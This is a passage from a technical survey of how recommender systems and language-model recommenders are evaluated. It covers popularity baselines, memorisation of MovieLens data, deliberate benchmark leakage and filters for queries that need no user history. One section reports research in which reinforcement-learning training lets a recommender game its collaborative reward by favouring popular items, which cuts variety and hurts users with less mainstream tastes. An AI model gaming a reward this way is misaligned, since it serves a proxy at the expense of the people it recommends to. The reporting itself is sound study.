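| BPR (trained for ranking) | 0.0071 | 0.0408 |
| SASRec | 0.0136 | 0.0647 |

For likes, all three personalised methods beat MostPop, with SASRec scoring five times as high, but all three lost to DecayPop. For listens, all three beat both baselines. One likely reason is that people replay old favourites, which appear in their histories, but usually like a track only once. The result for likes also depends on how many tracks the test scores. SASRec beat DecayPop when the test scored the first 100, even though the researchers lacked the computing power to tune SASRec.

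De Pauw and Goethals (2025), in *Discrete-event Tensor Factorization*, tuned the time window of their popularity baseline. On three datasets split at fixed dates, the best windows were between 1 and 20 days. No personalised method beat the baseline for recipes on Food.com. For clothes at the retailer H&M, the baseline beat every model that ignored time.

They also tried adding recent popularity to personalised models by multiplying each predicted score by a simple factor:

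$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{score} \times \left(\frac{\text{recent interactions}}{\text{all interactions}}\right)^{v}.$$

The exponent v controls the strength of the adjustment. Suppose two jackets have each sold 1,000 units, but the first sold 100 of them in the past week and the second sold 10. If v is 1, the factor is 0.1 for the first jacket and 0.01 for the second, for every customer. This adjustment raised the scores of EASE, a simple model that compares items with those in the user's history, by more than 200% and moved it from second-last place to first. The adjustment added no information about individual users, so an increase this large can come entirely from recency. The adjusted model still beat the popularity baseline on H&M and on Netflix ratings, which suggests that users' histories helped there.

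Language models have had mixed results against popularity baselines. In *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026) gave two older models, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, lists of what each user liked, asked for 50 recommendations and scored the first ten. On a small MovieLens dataset, the popularity baseline had an NDCG of 0.149, ChatGPT-3.5 0.148 and ChatGPT-4 0.182, while the best collaborative filtering method reached 0.283. On Facebook data about books, the popularity baseline scored 0.009 and ChatGPT-4 0.093.

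On films, ChatGPT-3.5 and the popularity baseline scored almost the same with very different recommendations. Across all users, the baseline recommended 40 different films and ChatGPT-3.5 recommended 591, and ChatGPT-3.5's picks had half as many interactions on average. A model that only matches the popularity baseline's score therefore isn't necessarily ranking by popularity. Di Palma and colleagues also cite a memorisation rate of about 81% for GPT-4 on the larger MovieLens-1M, so GPT-4's lead over the baseline on films may be partly due to having seen the data.

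*Rushes* (Xu, Leandro et al., 2026) tests how well language models predict people's choices in interactive stories. At each decision point, players choose what happens next, usually from four options. The dataset contains 44,226 choices by 8,167 Xbox users. Everyone who reaches a given point sees the same options, apart from small differences in wording, so no option is more popular just because more players saw it.

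| Method | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 without history | 30.9% |
| SASRec | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 with history | 34.2% |
| Popularity | 36.4% |
| Matrix factorisation | 37.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scored 3.3 points higher when given the player's history, but still scored below the popularity baseline. The baseline used other players' votes, while GPT-5 saw only the story, the options and the player's own earlier choices. GPT-5 may have lost because it lacked information about other players, because it made too little use of the player's history, or both; we can't tell which from the scores. Matrix factorisation, which learns from all players' choices, scored only 1.3 points above popularity, and the confidence intervals overlap.

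The difference between light and heavy users was also the reverse of that in MovieLens. Popularity correctly predicted 37.8% of choices by people who had played at least two games and 35.2% by people who had played one. This may be partly because keen players don't run out of popular options the way keen filmgoers run out of famous films.

In *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested up to 17 large language models on five datasets and found that recommenders based on them beat conventional ones by up to 170% in NDCG@10. This comparison does not by itself show how much either type's score depends on users' histories.

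### What a lead over popularity proves

Suppose a garden shop makes 500 sales in the winter half of the year and 500 in the summer half. Plant pots account for 150 sales in each half, snow shovels for 250 of the winter sales, and hoses for 250 of the summer sales. Pots are the bestseller overall, so MostPop recommends them all year and gets a Hit@1 of 0.30. A program that recommends shovels in winter and hoses in summer gets 0.50, even though it gives every customer on a given day the same recommendation.

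The date is only one source of such a lead. If customers type in what they are looking for, a program can rank the bestsellers in the matching category. In an interactive story, it can work out which option suits the plot. A personalised model may pick up all of these cues during training, so its lead over MostPop may reflect them as well as what it learned from users' histories.

Let B be the score of a baseline, and let B* be the best expected score that any recommender could get from the date, the request and the candidates without information about the user. No baseline of this kind can expect to beat B*. Sampling noise aside, it follows that

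$$\text{model} - B^{*} \le \text{model} - B.$$

A model's lead over a baseline is therefore an upper limit on its lead over B*, which is the lead that matters. In the garden shop, a model that scores 0.55 is 25 points ahead of MostPop but only 5 points ahead of the seasonal program, and a program that also checked the weather forecast might match the model. A lead over B* would prove that the model uses information about its users, but nobody knows B* on real data.

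Researchers can push B closer to B* by tuning the time window and counting within categories. But a model without a user's history can also use information that no count contains. For example, a language model asked for a birthday present for a six-year-old can rule out most of a shop's catalogue without knowing what sells or who is asking.

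## What can a language model guess without knowing the user?

A conventional recommender starts with no information about the items. Matrix factorisation, for example, treats a film as a column in a table and learns about it only from who rated it. A language model first learns from an enormous amount of text, including discussions of many of the same films, books and products.

A language model can work out that a shopper who asks for "moisturiser for dry skin" doesn't want a lipstick, and that someone who has just bought a printer will need ink. Given two films, it can often tell which is more famous. And if the test comes from a public dataset, the model's training text may have included the answers.

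### What the request gives away

Suppose the moisturiser request comes with 30 candidates: the target and 29 random products from a beauty shop. Suppose also that 24 are other kinds of product, such as shampoos and lipsticks, and that two of the six moisturisers are for oily skin. A model that rules out those 26 products and guesses among the remaining four has an expected Hit@1 of 0.25, compared with 0.033 for a random order. General knowledge about shoppers can raise this further. If one of the four is a one-litre tub for beauty salons and another costs £200, nearly everyone will buy one of the other two, and Hit@1 approaches 0.5.

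None of this reasoning concerns the person who asked. It would help much less if all 30 candidates were ordinary moisturisers for dry skin.

The wording of the candidates can also reveal the target. Suppose the people building a benchmark copy the target's description from a real shop and have a language model write the negatives. The real description may be longer, sound less like an advertisement, or include an odd detail such as a pump that sticks. One simple check is to rank the candidates by length alone. If that clearly beats chance, any language model tested on the benchmark could be using length too. Rewriting all the descriptions in one style and at one length would show how much the scores depend on such cues.

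*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies the ways that training data can spoil a test. These include cases where the test items are new but follow a pattern so common in the training text that the model can skip the intended reasoning. A query about a new parent choosing between nappies, a drill and a tent would have this problem, and a search for copied text would not detect it.

### What goes with what

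In *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation*, Hu (2025) tested dozens of language models on more than 38,000 questions built from Amazon, MovieLens and Netflix data. Some questions were about which items people often buy or watch together, such as an HDMI cable and a USB extension cable. Leading models put the right item first 75% of the time on these questions, but only 13% of the time when they had to match items to users.

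The comparison is imperfect in two ways. The "right" answers to the matching questions come from a neural recommender, so the 13% measures agreement with that recommender, not with people's choices. Also, only 118 of the questions about items that go together concern Amazon products, while about 5,000 concern films. Still, noisy and fake user profiles made little difference to most of the results, which is consistent with the models relying little on the profiles.

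Whether the cable example is a shortcut depends on where the first purchase appears. If the shopper's current basket is part of the request, the model can give everyone with that basket the same answer without using their history. If the HDMI cable appears only in the history, the model uses the history and its gain from history will be positive, although it has learned more about a particular errand than about the shopper's taste.

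### Fame without sales figures

Popular things get written about more, so a language model can learn what is popular from its training text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, studied this with the OLMo models, whose training text is public. They counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in 7.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They then repeatedly asked the models which of two items was more popular and combined the answers into rankings. The larger model's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.80 with the counts across the five types, and 0.72 for products.

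The sample inflates these figures because it contains only the 200 most-mentioned and 200 least-mentioned entities of each type. The correlation was 0.51 within the most-mentioned group and 0.31 within the least-mentioned group. So the model can probably distinguish a blockbuster from an obscure film but is much less reliable at ranking two blockbusters.

An item's fame can also differ from its sales. A shop may sell more bin bags than anything else, yet hardly anyone writes about them. A language model can therefore beat a popularity baseline by recognising a famous item that is ranked too low by the shop's sales, again without knowing anything about the user.

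### Do language models favour popular items?

A model that recognises fame need not recommend by it. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, gave four models the films that a MovieLens user had watched and asked for ten more. They took a film's number of ratings as its popularity and compared the recommendations with the user's own films:

$$\text{log popularity difference} = \text{mean } \log(\text{ratings}) \text{ of recommended films} - \text{mean } \log(\text{ratings}) \text{ of watched films}.$$

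Suppose a user watched films with 1,000 and 4,000 ratings, and the model recommends films with 2,000 and 8,000. The difference in the average log number of ratings is log 2, or about 0.69, so the recommended films are typically twice as popular. The logarithm keeps one very popular film from dominating the average.

| Recommender | Hit@10 | Log popularity difference | Popularity compared with the user's films |
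|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular films | 0.014 | 1.46 | 4.3 times |
| Item-based collaborative filtering | 0.282 | 0.96 | 2.6 times |
| User-based collaborative filtering | 0.411 | 0.63 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.067 | 0.68 | 2.0 times |
| Claude 1 | 0.057 | 0.57 | 1.8 times |
| GPT-4 | 0.081 | 0.39 | 1.5 times |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.054 | 0.38 | 1.5 times |

Three of the four language models favoured popular films less than either kind of collaborative filtering did. They were also far less accurate, so favouring popular items less doesn't show that a recommender personalises well. When the researchers told GPT-4 to recommend niche films, its log difference fell to −0.97 and its Hit@10 to 0.005. Most of its earlier hits had presumably been well-known films, although some of the niche suggestions weren't in the MovieLens catalogue and couldn't count as hits.

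Newer results are similar. In the ChatGPT experiments from the previous section, Di Palma and colleagues measured popularity as the average number of training interactions per recommended item.

| Dataset | Random items | ChatGPT-4 | Most accurate collaborative filter | Most popular items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 22 | 96 | 100 | 182 |
| Music | 32 | 102 | 153 | 348 |
| Books | 6 | 40 | 44 | 138 |

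ChatGPT-4 favoured popular items slightly less than the best collaborative filter for films and books, and clearly less for music. But its picks were still three to seven times as popular as random ones. For film users with at most ten interactions, ChatGPT-4 favoured popular items more than the collaborative filter did, with an average popularity of 103 compared with 65. It may fall back on famous films when it has little history to go on, though this didn't happen for music.

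The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a production streaming service. *When LLM-Based User Profiling Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation* (Sabouri, Hamidian and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of representing the tastes of 10,000 viewers. The simple way averages the embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) of the titles and descriptions of everything a person watched. The alternative has a language model describe the person's tastes in words, then embeds that description. The rest of the system was the same.

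Novelty here is the average of −log₂ p over the recommended items, where p is the share of viewers who had watched the item. A programme scores 10 if one viewer in 1,024 had watched it, and 8 if one in 256 had. A 20% drop from 10 to 8 would therefore mean that the recommended programmes were four times as popular. The real factor is unknown because the company published only relative changes.

With written profiles, novelty in the first ten recommendations was 18% to 20% lower, and the recommendations covered about 80% less of the catalogue. Recall was also 22% to 31% lower, but written profiles improved it for a group of 1,761 viewers who watched nothing in the test period that they had watched before. That gain was statistically significant only over the first 100 recommendations.

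Sabouri and colleagues suspect that models trained on web text represent popular programmes in more detail, which biases the profiles towards them. Their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The profiles may also be too generic. A profile such as "enjoys crime dramas" fits many viewers, who would then all see the same crime dramas. *SPLiT*, an anonymous submission to the ICLR 2026 conference, offers some support for both ideas. It uses text similarity to estimate which genres a written profile suggests and which the user's history suggests, then compares the overall popularity of the two sets. The profiles often over-represented popular genres.

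These findings are compatible because the comparisons differ. Collaborative filtering learns from interaction counts, so it strongly favours popular items, while an average of programme descriptions contains no direct information about popularity. A language model can easily favour popular items less than the first method and more than the second. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that off-the-shelf models often favour popular items less than traditional recommenders do, but may amplify the bias in other cases.

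### A lean that comes from later training

Many recommenders built on language models are trained further on interaction data, which can make them favour popular items more. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports on a model that recommends titles in response to requests from Reddit. After reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, the average number of times a recommended item appeared in the training data rose from 131 to 185. The number of different items it recommended fell from 5,158 to 3,566. Recall over the first 20 recommendations rose from 30% to 44% for the most popular fifth of items, but only from 10% to 12% for the less popular half.

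Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, traced a similar effect to its source. Their reward was the score r(u, i) that a collaborative model gives item i for user u. They split it into two parts:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i),$$

where m(i) is the item's average score across users and ε(u, i) is how far this user's score departs from that average. Only ε depends on the user. They then trained the model on different parts of the score and tested it on 15,750 buyers of beauty products.

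| Reward used in training | Hit@10 | Different items ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 0.0851 | 1,317 |
| Full score | 0.0843 | 837 |
| Item average only | 0.0318 | 32 |
| Full score minus item average | 0.0813 | 1,830 |

Training on the full score left Hit@10 almost unchanged but cut the variety of items ranked first by more than a third. A benchmark that reports only Hit@10 would not show this change. Recommendations got worse for people with less mainstream tastes. For users whose target item was of middling popularity, Hit@10 dropped by 9% to 56% across the four combinations of dataset and item encoding. The item average differs from a count of interactions, though it is related to it, and both give an item the same score for every user.

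### Test data the model has already seen

MovieLens-1M has been on the web for years, and researchers still use it heavily. *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?* (Di Palma, Merra and colleagues, 2025) found it in 17% of the papers at one leading conference in 2024 and 22% at another, and tested whether nine language models could reproduce the dataset.

The researchers told the model to act as the dataset, showed it a few film numbers with their titles, and then gave it another film number and expected the title. They counted an answer only if it matched the dataset exactly. They used similar prompts to request a user's gender, age, occupation and postcode from the user's number, and to request the next film in a user's record. They also had each model recommend films in the ordinary way.

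| Model | Film titles recovered | User details recovered | Interactions recovered | Hit@1 as a recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% | 0.280 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 0.032 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% | 0.198 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.7% | 13.6% | 3.8% | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 7.7% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.229 |

The memorisation rate of about 81% that other papers cite for GPT-4 is therefore for film titles. Its rate for interactions, which contain the test answers, was 9%. Popular films were easier to recover. GPT-4o reproduced 89% of titles in the most popular fifth and 64% in the least popular fifth, while Llama-3.1 405B reproduced 20% and 6%.

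Models that recovered more of the dataset tended to recommend better, but larger models generally do better at both, so the link may not be causal. Llama-3.3 70B is a clear exception to the pattern, as it recovered the fewest user details and interactions of the nine models but had the third-highest Hit@1.

GPT-4o's lead over conventional methods in the memorisation study is also hard to interpret. Its NDCG@10 was 0.195, compared with 0.036 for the best conventional method. In the ChatGPT experiments, which used a smaller MovieLens dataset, the best collaborative filter scored well above ChatGPT-4. The datasets and set-ups differ, but a reversal this large suggests that the memorisation study's baselines were weak, so memorisation may explain less of GPT-4o's lead than it first appears to.

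In a follow-up, *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for better prompts for the two smallest Llama models. The best prompts recovered 18% and 26% of film titles, compared with 2% and 3% for the handwritten ones. But they recovered less than 0.1% of user details and ratings, whereas the earlier study had reported 11% to 13% of user details and about 6% of ratings. The earlier study's figures for titles are therefore probably too low, and its figures for user details and ratings are much less certain.

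Colacicco and colleagues also trained a probe on one model's internal activity to separate real film titles from invented ones, with up to 94% accuracy. They note that the model may just recognise what a real title looks like, so this doesn't prove memorisation. The same method did no better than guessing for users and ratings.

### Leaking the data on purpose

A direct way to measure the effect of a leak is to create one. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, started with the open model Vicuna-7B and gave it extra training on recommendation data. One version saw 10% of the benchmark itself, including some of the test records. Another saw data from other domains, such as music, news and visits to places. A third saw both. The researchers then built recommenders on each version and compared them with recommenders built on the original model. These are the AUC scores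 on MovieLens-1M, where 0.5 is chance:

| Recommender | No leak | Same-domain leak | Other-domain data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TALLRec | 0.704 | 0.880 | 0.523 | 0.622 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.723 | 0.823 | 0.635 | 0.769 |
| BinLLM | 0.738 | 0.846 | 0.623 | 0.782 |

Every score rose with data from the same domain and fell with data from other domains. TALLRec, which relies on the language model alone, had the largest gains and losses. The other two also use collaborative filtering, which seems to have made their scores change less.

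Recalling leaked answers can't explain the whole rise. If the leak contained a tenth of the test records, as the sampling method implies, 19% of the pairs that AUC compares would include at least one leaked record. Ranking all of those pairs correctly would raise TALLRec's AUC from 0.704 to about 0.76, well short of 0.880. Much of the gain may come from extra training on film ratings, which would be legitimate if it used only training records.

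The harm from other-domain data may come more from its format than its subject. Consumer reviews from Epinions, which have the same format as the MovieLens data, made little difference to the scores, while music tags and sports products lowered them.

A leak can also change which system scores higher. On Amazon books, BinLLM beat a method called PersonPrompt by 0.821 to 0.721 before the mixed leak, but lost by 0.746 to 0.771 after it. Leaks may also happen after pretraining. *Memorization in LLM-Based Generative Recommendation* (2026) studies what models memorise at that stage, while they are learning to recommend.

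### Telling memory from taste

A model that has memorised the data can appear to rely on popularity or to personalise, depending on what it memorised. If it mainly memorised famous titles, it will suggest them to everybody, and its score will stay about the same without the user's history. If it memorised individual users' records, it can use the history to find the right one. For example, someone who watched a particular 40 films in a particular order is probably user 1,734, whose next film is in the dataset. Removing the history or swapping it for another user's would then make the score fall sharply, just as it would for a model that had inferred the user's taste.

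The recommendation prompt in the MovieLens-1M study included the user's number in the dataset. A simple test for memorisation would be to change that number and keep the same list of films. The evidence of the user's taste would be the same, so a lower score would suggest that the model had used the number to recall the user's record. An unchanged score would not rule out recall, because the films alone may identify the user.

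A better test uses choices that people made after the model's training text was collected. Three invented models show the difference in Hit@1:

| How the model finds the target | Old data, with history | Old data, no history | New data, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers famous titles | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Remembers this user's record | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Works out the user's taste | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

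*Test of Time* (2025) describes this comparison of scores before and after a training cut-off as an established check in coding and mathematics, as is rewriting known questions to see whether scores drop. A recommendation benchmark could adapt the second check by replacing some films in a user's history with close substitutes, which would keep most of the evidence of taste but make the record harder for the model to recognise.

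The new data may also be harder to predict. One way to check is to run matrix factorisation on both periods, training it each time only on earlier interactions. If the language model's score falls from 0.30 to 0.15 while matrix factorisation's falls from 0.25 to 0.24, harder data is unlikely to explain most of the language model's drop.

The user choices in a benchmark have to be new. *Benchmark Contamination* warns that a benchmark can be contaminated from the day it is made if its source material was already in the training text. A test assembled this year from ten-year-old Amazon reviews has that problem, even if the test is unpublished.

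## How are queries that need no user history filtered out?

The no-history filter is one way to deal with queries that a language model can solve without knowing the user. Researchers give a model every query without the user's history, remove the ones it solves, and use the rest for testing.

### The steps

1. Choose one or more filter models.
2. Remove the user's history from each query, leaving the request and the candidates as they are.
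3. Have each filter model rank the candidates several times, shuffling them before each run.
4. Compute the solve rate, which is the share of runs in which the model ranked the target first.
5. Drop the query if the solve rate is above a chosen threshold.

With s(q) for the solve rate of query q and τ for the threshold, the rule is

$$s(q) = \frac{\text{runs with the target in first place}}{\text{all runs}}, \qquad \text{keep } q \text{ if } s(q) \le \tau.$$

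If a new parent is choosing between nappies, a drill and a tent, a filter model will pick the nappies in ten runs out of ten, so the query is removed. A query stays in the benchmark when the choice is harder, such as between ten similar crime novels, where the model may put the target first once or twice in ten runs.

The filter models should come from different families, since related models tend to make the same guesses. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test whose developers filtered the questions with eight models, four of them from the Llama 2 family.

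Shuffling matters because a language model may favour whatever comes first in the list. The runs also need some randomness, because if the model gives the same answer every time, ten runs provide no more information than one.

The threshold has to allow for lucky guesses. With ten candidates, a model guessing at random ranks the target first in a tenth of its runs on average. If a single hit in ten runs disqualified a query, the filter would remove 65% of the queries on which the model can only guess.

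### Replies that changed someone's mind

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". In *PRIME*, Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang turned this into a recommendation task. The query is a post with a list of replies to it, and the target is a reply that won a delta. The negatives are other direct replies to the same post, so matching the topic is not enough to find the target.

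The user history consists of the author's earlier posts and the replies to them. The researchers took histories from 2013 to 2022 and test cases from 2023 and 2024, partly because many of the models they tested had training text that ended in 2023. They included only authors who had awarded at least ten deltas in the earlier period and at least one in the later period, which left 327 queries by 56 authors.

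An author's history can help predict which replies will persuade them. One author in the dataset had long cared about sound research methods, which is a reason to expect that a reply exposing flawed data would persuade them. But some arguments would persuade almost anyone, and a model can recognise those without knowing who wrote the post. Length may also be a cue, since the replies that won deltas in the final dataset average 200 tokens and the others 106.

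Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, served as filters. Each model ran ten times on every query without the history, ranking the target against nine negatives sampled from the same discussion. A query stayed if its Hit@1 was at most 0.3 and its Hit@3 was at most 0.5. Both limits are above chance, which is 0.10 for Hit@1 and 0.30 for Hit@3.

The filter removed 194 queries, including every query by 15 of the authors. That left 133 queries (41% of the original set) by 41 authors.

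### What ten runs can tell apart

Suppose that a filter model has the same probability p of ranking the target first in every run, and that the runs are independent. With ten runs, a Hit@1 of at most 0.3 means no more than three hits, so

$$P(\text{query stays}) = \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

The table gives this probability for several values of p, along with what the same threshold would do with one run or 100 runs.

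| True solve rate | Stays after 1 run | Stays after 10 runs | Stays after 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (chance) | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 88% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 65% | 55% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 17% | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Filtering with ten runs keeps nearly all the queries on which the model can only guess and removes nearly all those it solves 70% of the time. For queries between these two levels, whether they are kept depends a good deal on chance. A single run is a poor filter because it drops one in ten of the queries that need the user history and keeps half of those the model solves half the time.

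Some queries that the model can often solve without history pass the filter by chance, and they raise its score on the remaining set. For example, if 100 queries have a true solve rate of 0.1 and another 100 have a rate of 0.5, about 99 of the first group and 17 of the second remain after ten runs. The model's expected Hit@1 without history falls from 0.30 to 0.16, which is still above the 0.10 expected from guessing.

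The Hit@3 limit removes some queries that pass the Hit@1 limit. For example, a query whose target ranks in the top three in 70% of runs, but seldom first, has only a 15% chance of passing the Hit@3 limit. A query on which one model can only guess passes both limits about 95% of the time.

Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang do not say whether the limits apply to each model separately or to the average of the two, and the choice can change which queries stay. Suppose Llama's true solve rate for a query is 0.5 and Qwen's is 0.1. Under the Hit@1 limit alone, the query has a 17% chance of staying if both models must meet the limit, and a 61% chance if only their average must. Applying the limit to each model is always at least as strict, because two scores of at most 0.3 cannot average more than 0.3.

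If both models had been guessing on all 327 queries, about 89% or 98% would have stayed. Only 41% did, so either way, many of the targets must have been findable without the author's history.

### When every model has to fail

Other researchers have built similar filters for benchmarks of personal assistants. These benchmarks closely resemble recommendation because the model chooses between ready-made replies, and the right one depends on what the user said in earlier conversations.

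*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulates users whose preferences change over six months of conversation. For instance, a user who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and then prefers direct advice, without saying that their preference has changed. Each question offers five replies that suit different preferences. Language models wrote the replies, so small differences between them might reveal the right one.

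Five filter models answered each question without the full history, and a question stayed only if all five got it wrong. Of 45,006 candidate questions, 4,245 (9.4%) stayed.

This rule can discard most of the questions it is meant to keep. If nobody can do better than chance on a five-option question without the history, five models guessing independently will all miss it with probability 0.8⁵, or 33%. The filter would therefore discard two thirds of such questions. If it required only three of the five models to be wrong, it would keep 94% of them.

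Li and colleagues tried this looser rule too. With it, the 25 models they tested scored 11.9 percentage points higher on average when given the history. Some of that rise presumably comes from questions that a model can answer without the history. The strict rule also selects questions on which the obvious guess is wrong, which is how ten of the 25 models could score below the 20% expected from random choice.

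If every model gets a question wrong, the question may need the history or may just be bad. To check for bad questions, Li and colleagues gave three human annotators 60 questions about changed preferences, along with the earlier preference and the conversation about the life event. At least two of the three chose the intended new preference for 87% of the questions.

*ARCH-B* (2026), a test of how well models understand architecture, makes human review a regular step after the filter. Its developers ran four models on 2,200 generated questions. Manual review then covered the 1,013 questions that at most half of the models answered correctly, including 147 that none did.

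### Profiles and rewritten options

Which queries a filter removes depends on what information it hides from the model. Many systems store a short profile of the user, including details such as age and occupation, as well as a history. A model that can't answer a query without any user information may still answer it easily from the profile alone. If the profile describes a retired fisherman, the model might guess that he would rather spend his holiday by a lake than in a city. A correct guess would rely on a stereotype and wouldn't show whether the model can learn from his history.

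One part of *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 505 multiple-choice questions about ten simulated users whose preferences change over time. The researchers rejected a candidate question if a model could answer it from the user's profile alone, or with neither the profile nor the history. When a user's preference contradicts a stereotype, at least one wrong option matches that stereotype, which can mislead a model that guesses from it. Questions about changing preferences often include an outdated preference as a wrong option.

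If each check relies on a single answer, chance also has a large effect here. With four options, a question that needs the history passes each check 75% of the time, and passes both 56% of the time if the answers are independent.

If a model could answer an otherwise useful question with no information, Xu and colleagues did not discard it but had a language model rewrite the options to make the right answer harder to guess and the wrong ones more plausible. This saves questions that take a lot of work to produce, but the new versions need checking again. According to the paper's text, a rewritten question had to pass both checks, but the pseudocode repeats only the check with no information. If the program followed the pseudocode, a rewrite could have made a question answerable from the profile without anyone noticing.

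Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *PersonaMem-v2*, also require questions that a chatbot cannot answer correctly without the conversation history. They had GPT-5 write and check the questions, combining several votes at each stage. The checks also covered whether the right option matched the user's preference and whether any wrong option did. About 30% of the generated questions passed every check.

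### Asking whether tastes can differ

All of these filters are based on whether a model finds the answer. Another approach is to filter out requests whose answer couldn't depend on the user, such as "What is 2 + 2?"

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches to build PersonalRewardBench, which they present in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They used data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, two collections in which people compared answers from different chatbots. Each test case consists of a user's request and two answers, and the model has to predict which answer that user preferred.

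The researchers first kept only users with at least five such pairs, so that some could serve as history and others as test targets. They then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether two reasonable people could disagree about which answer was better. A request to explain gravity to a five-year-old passed, since people may want different tones and levels of detail, but a request to sort seven numbers did not. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers' own labels 83% of the time, so it probably misjudged about one case in six.

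Finally, Ryan and colleagues had five language models pick the better answer in each remaining pair, showing each model the two answers in both orders. They dropped the pairs where all five chose the same answer.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena: pairs (users) | PRISM: pairs (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 (13,383) | 68,371 (1,396) |
| Users with at least five pairs | 10,092 (1,004) | 52,580 (1,294) |
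| Requests open to personalisation | 3,927 (353) | 26,663 (734) |
| Models not unanimous | 1,338 (131) | 16,705 (720) |

The filter kept only 4% of the Chatbot Arena pairs, compared with 24% of the PRISM pairs. PRISM concentrates on values and controversial opinions, where people are likely to disagree, while many Chatbot Arena users ask about software or try to trick the models.

The filter had to consider the answers as well as the request. For example, the last stage removed a request for films similar to the video game *Factorio*. Tastes in films differ, so user history could have helped with this request, but all five models agreed on which of the two answers was better. One answer may have been poor, in which case the user's choice is weak evidence of their taste.

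Ryan and colleagues meant the last stage to remove pairs where the better answer is obvious and pairs where the user picked a nonsensical answer by mistake or as a prank. If five models all miss the user's choice between two answers, they have all picked the same one. HorizonBench's rule would keep such a case, while PersonalRewardBench's filter is meant to remove it. The user might have chosen by mistake, but the choice might also reflect an unusual taste, which is where a user's history should help most.

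The table compares what each filter kept with what it would have kept if all the models had guessed independently.

| Dataset | A query stays if | Kept under pure guessing | Actually kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View | Two models stay within the Hit@1 and Hit@3 limits | 89% or 98% | 41% |
| HorizonBench | All five models are wrong | 33% | 9% |
| Chatbot Arena, last stage | Five models are not unanimous | At least 94% | 34% |
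| PRISM, last stage | Five models are not unanimous | At least 94% | 63% |

All four filters removed far more queries than guessing can explain. The percentages in the last column cannot be used to rank the datasets, because the filters' rules differ so much in strictness.

*PersonaFeedback* (2025) sampled 30,000 questions that people had asked chatbots, removed the factual ones and kept the subjective, open-ended ones. After limits on length and a manual check, 1,600 questions were left.

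Queries that need no user history can still be useful in a separate test of whether a model personalises when it shouldn't. If a filter removes them all, the benchmark can't detect this fault. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes general questions that a good assistant should answer without bringing up the user's hobbies. The eight systems tested scored between 75% and 87% on this task.

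### Where the idea came from

The no-history filter comes from tests of reading comprehension and common sense. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues hid the premise from a simple text classifier. It still got 67% of the answers right on SNLI, a standard dataset, where always giving the most common answer would get about a third. The people paid to write the hypotheses had left clues, such as often using words like "nobody" when they needed a contradiction.

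This is a hypothesis-only test, a type of partial-input test, in which researchers hide something the model is supposed to need. The no-history baseline is also a partial-input test, but it hides the user's history instead of the premise.

Other parts of a query can also be hidden to test whether they are needed. Requests in PMRecBench combine words with pictures, so Zhang and colleagues used two language models to check whether the words alone revealed what the user was looking for. If they did, a recommender could ignore the pictures. This check, along with checks that the requests were clear and did not describe the target, reduced 673 queries to 510. When the two models disagreed about a query, the researchers decided.

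Zellers, Bisk and colleagues removed such clues, rather than only measuring them, when they built SWAG, a test of common sense published in 2018. Each question describes a situation and offers four possible continuations, three of which a language model wrote. The researchers generated many more wrong continuations than they needed and trained classifiers to tell them from the real one. They replaced the wrong continuations that the classifiers spotted easily with harder ones, then repeated the process with new classifiers. They called this method adversarial filtering.

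AFLite, which Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues analysed in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), removes whole questions rather than changing their wrong answers. It trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and has each one predict the answers to the rest. It then removes the questions with the highest share of correct predictions, which is in effect their solve rate, and repeats the process. On SNLI, this reduced a strong model's accuracy from 92% to 62%. AFLite shows its classifiers the whole input, so it relies on them being too simple to solve the questions in the intended way. The no-history filter can use a capable model because it withholds the user history that the model is supposed to need.

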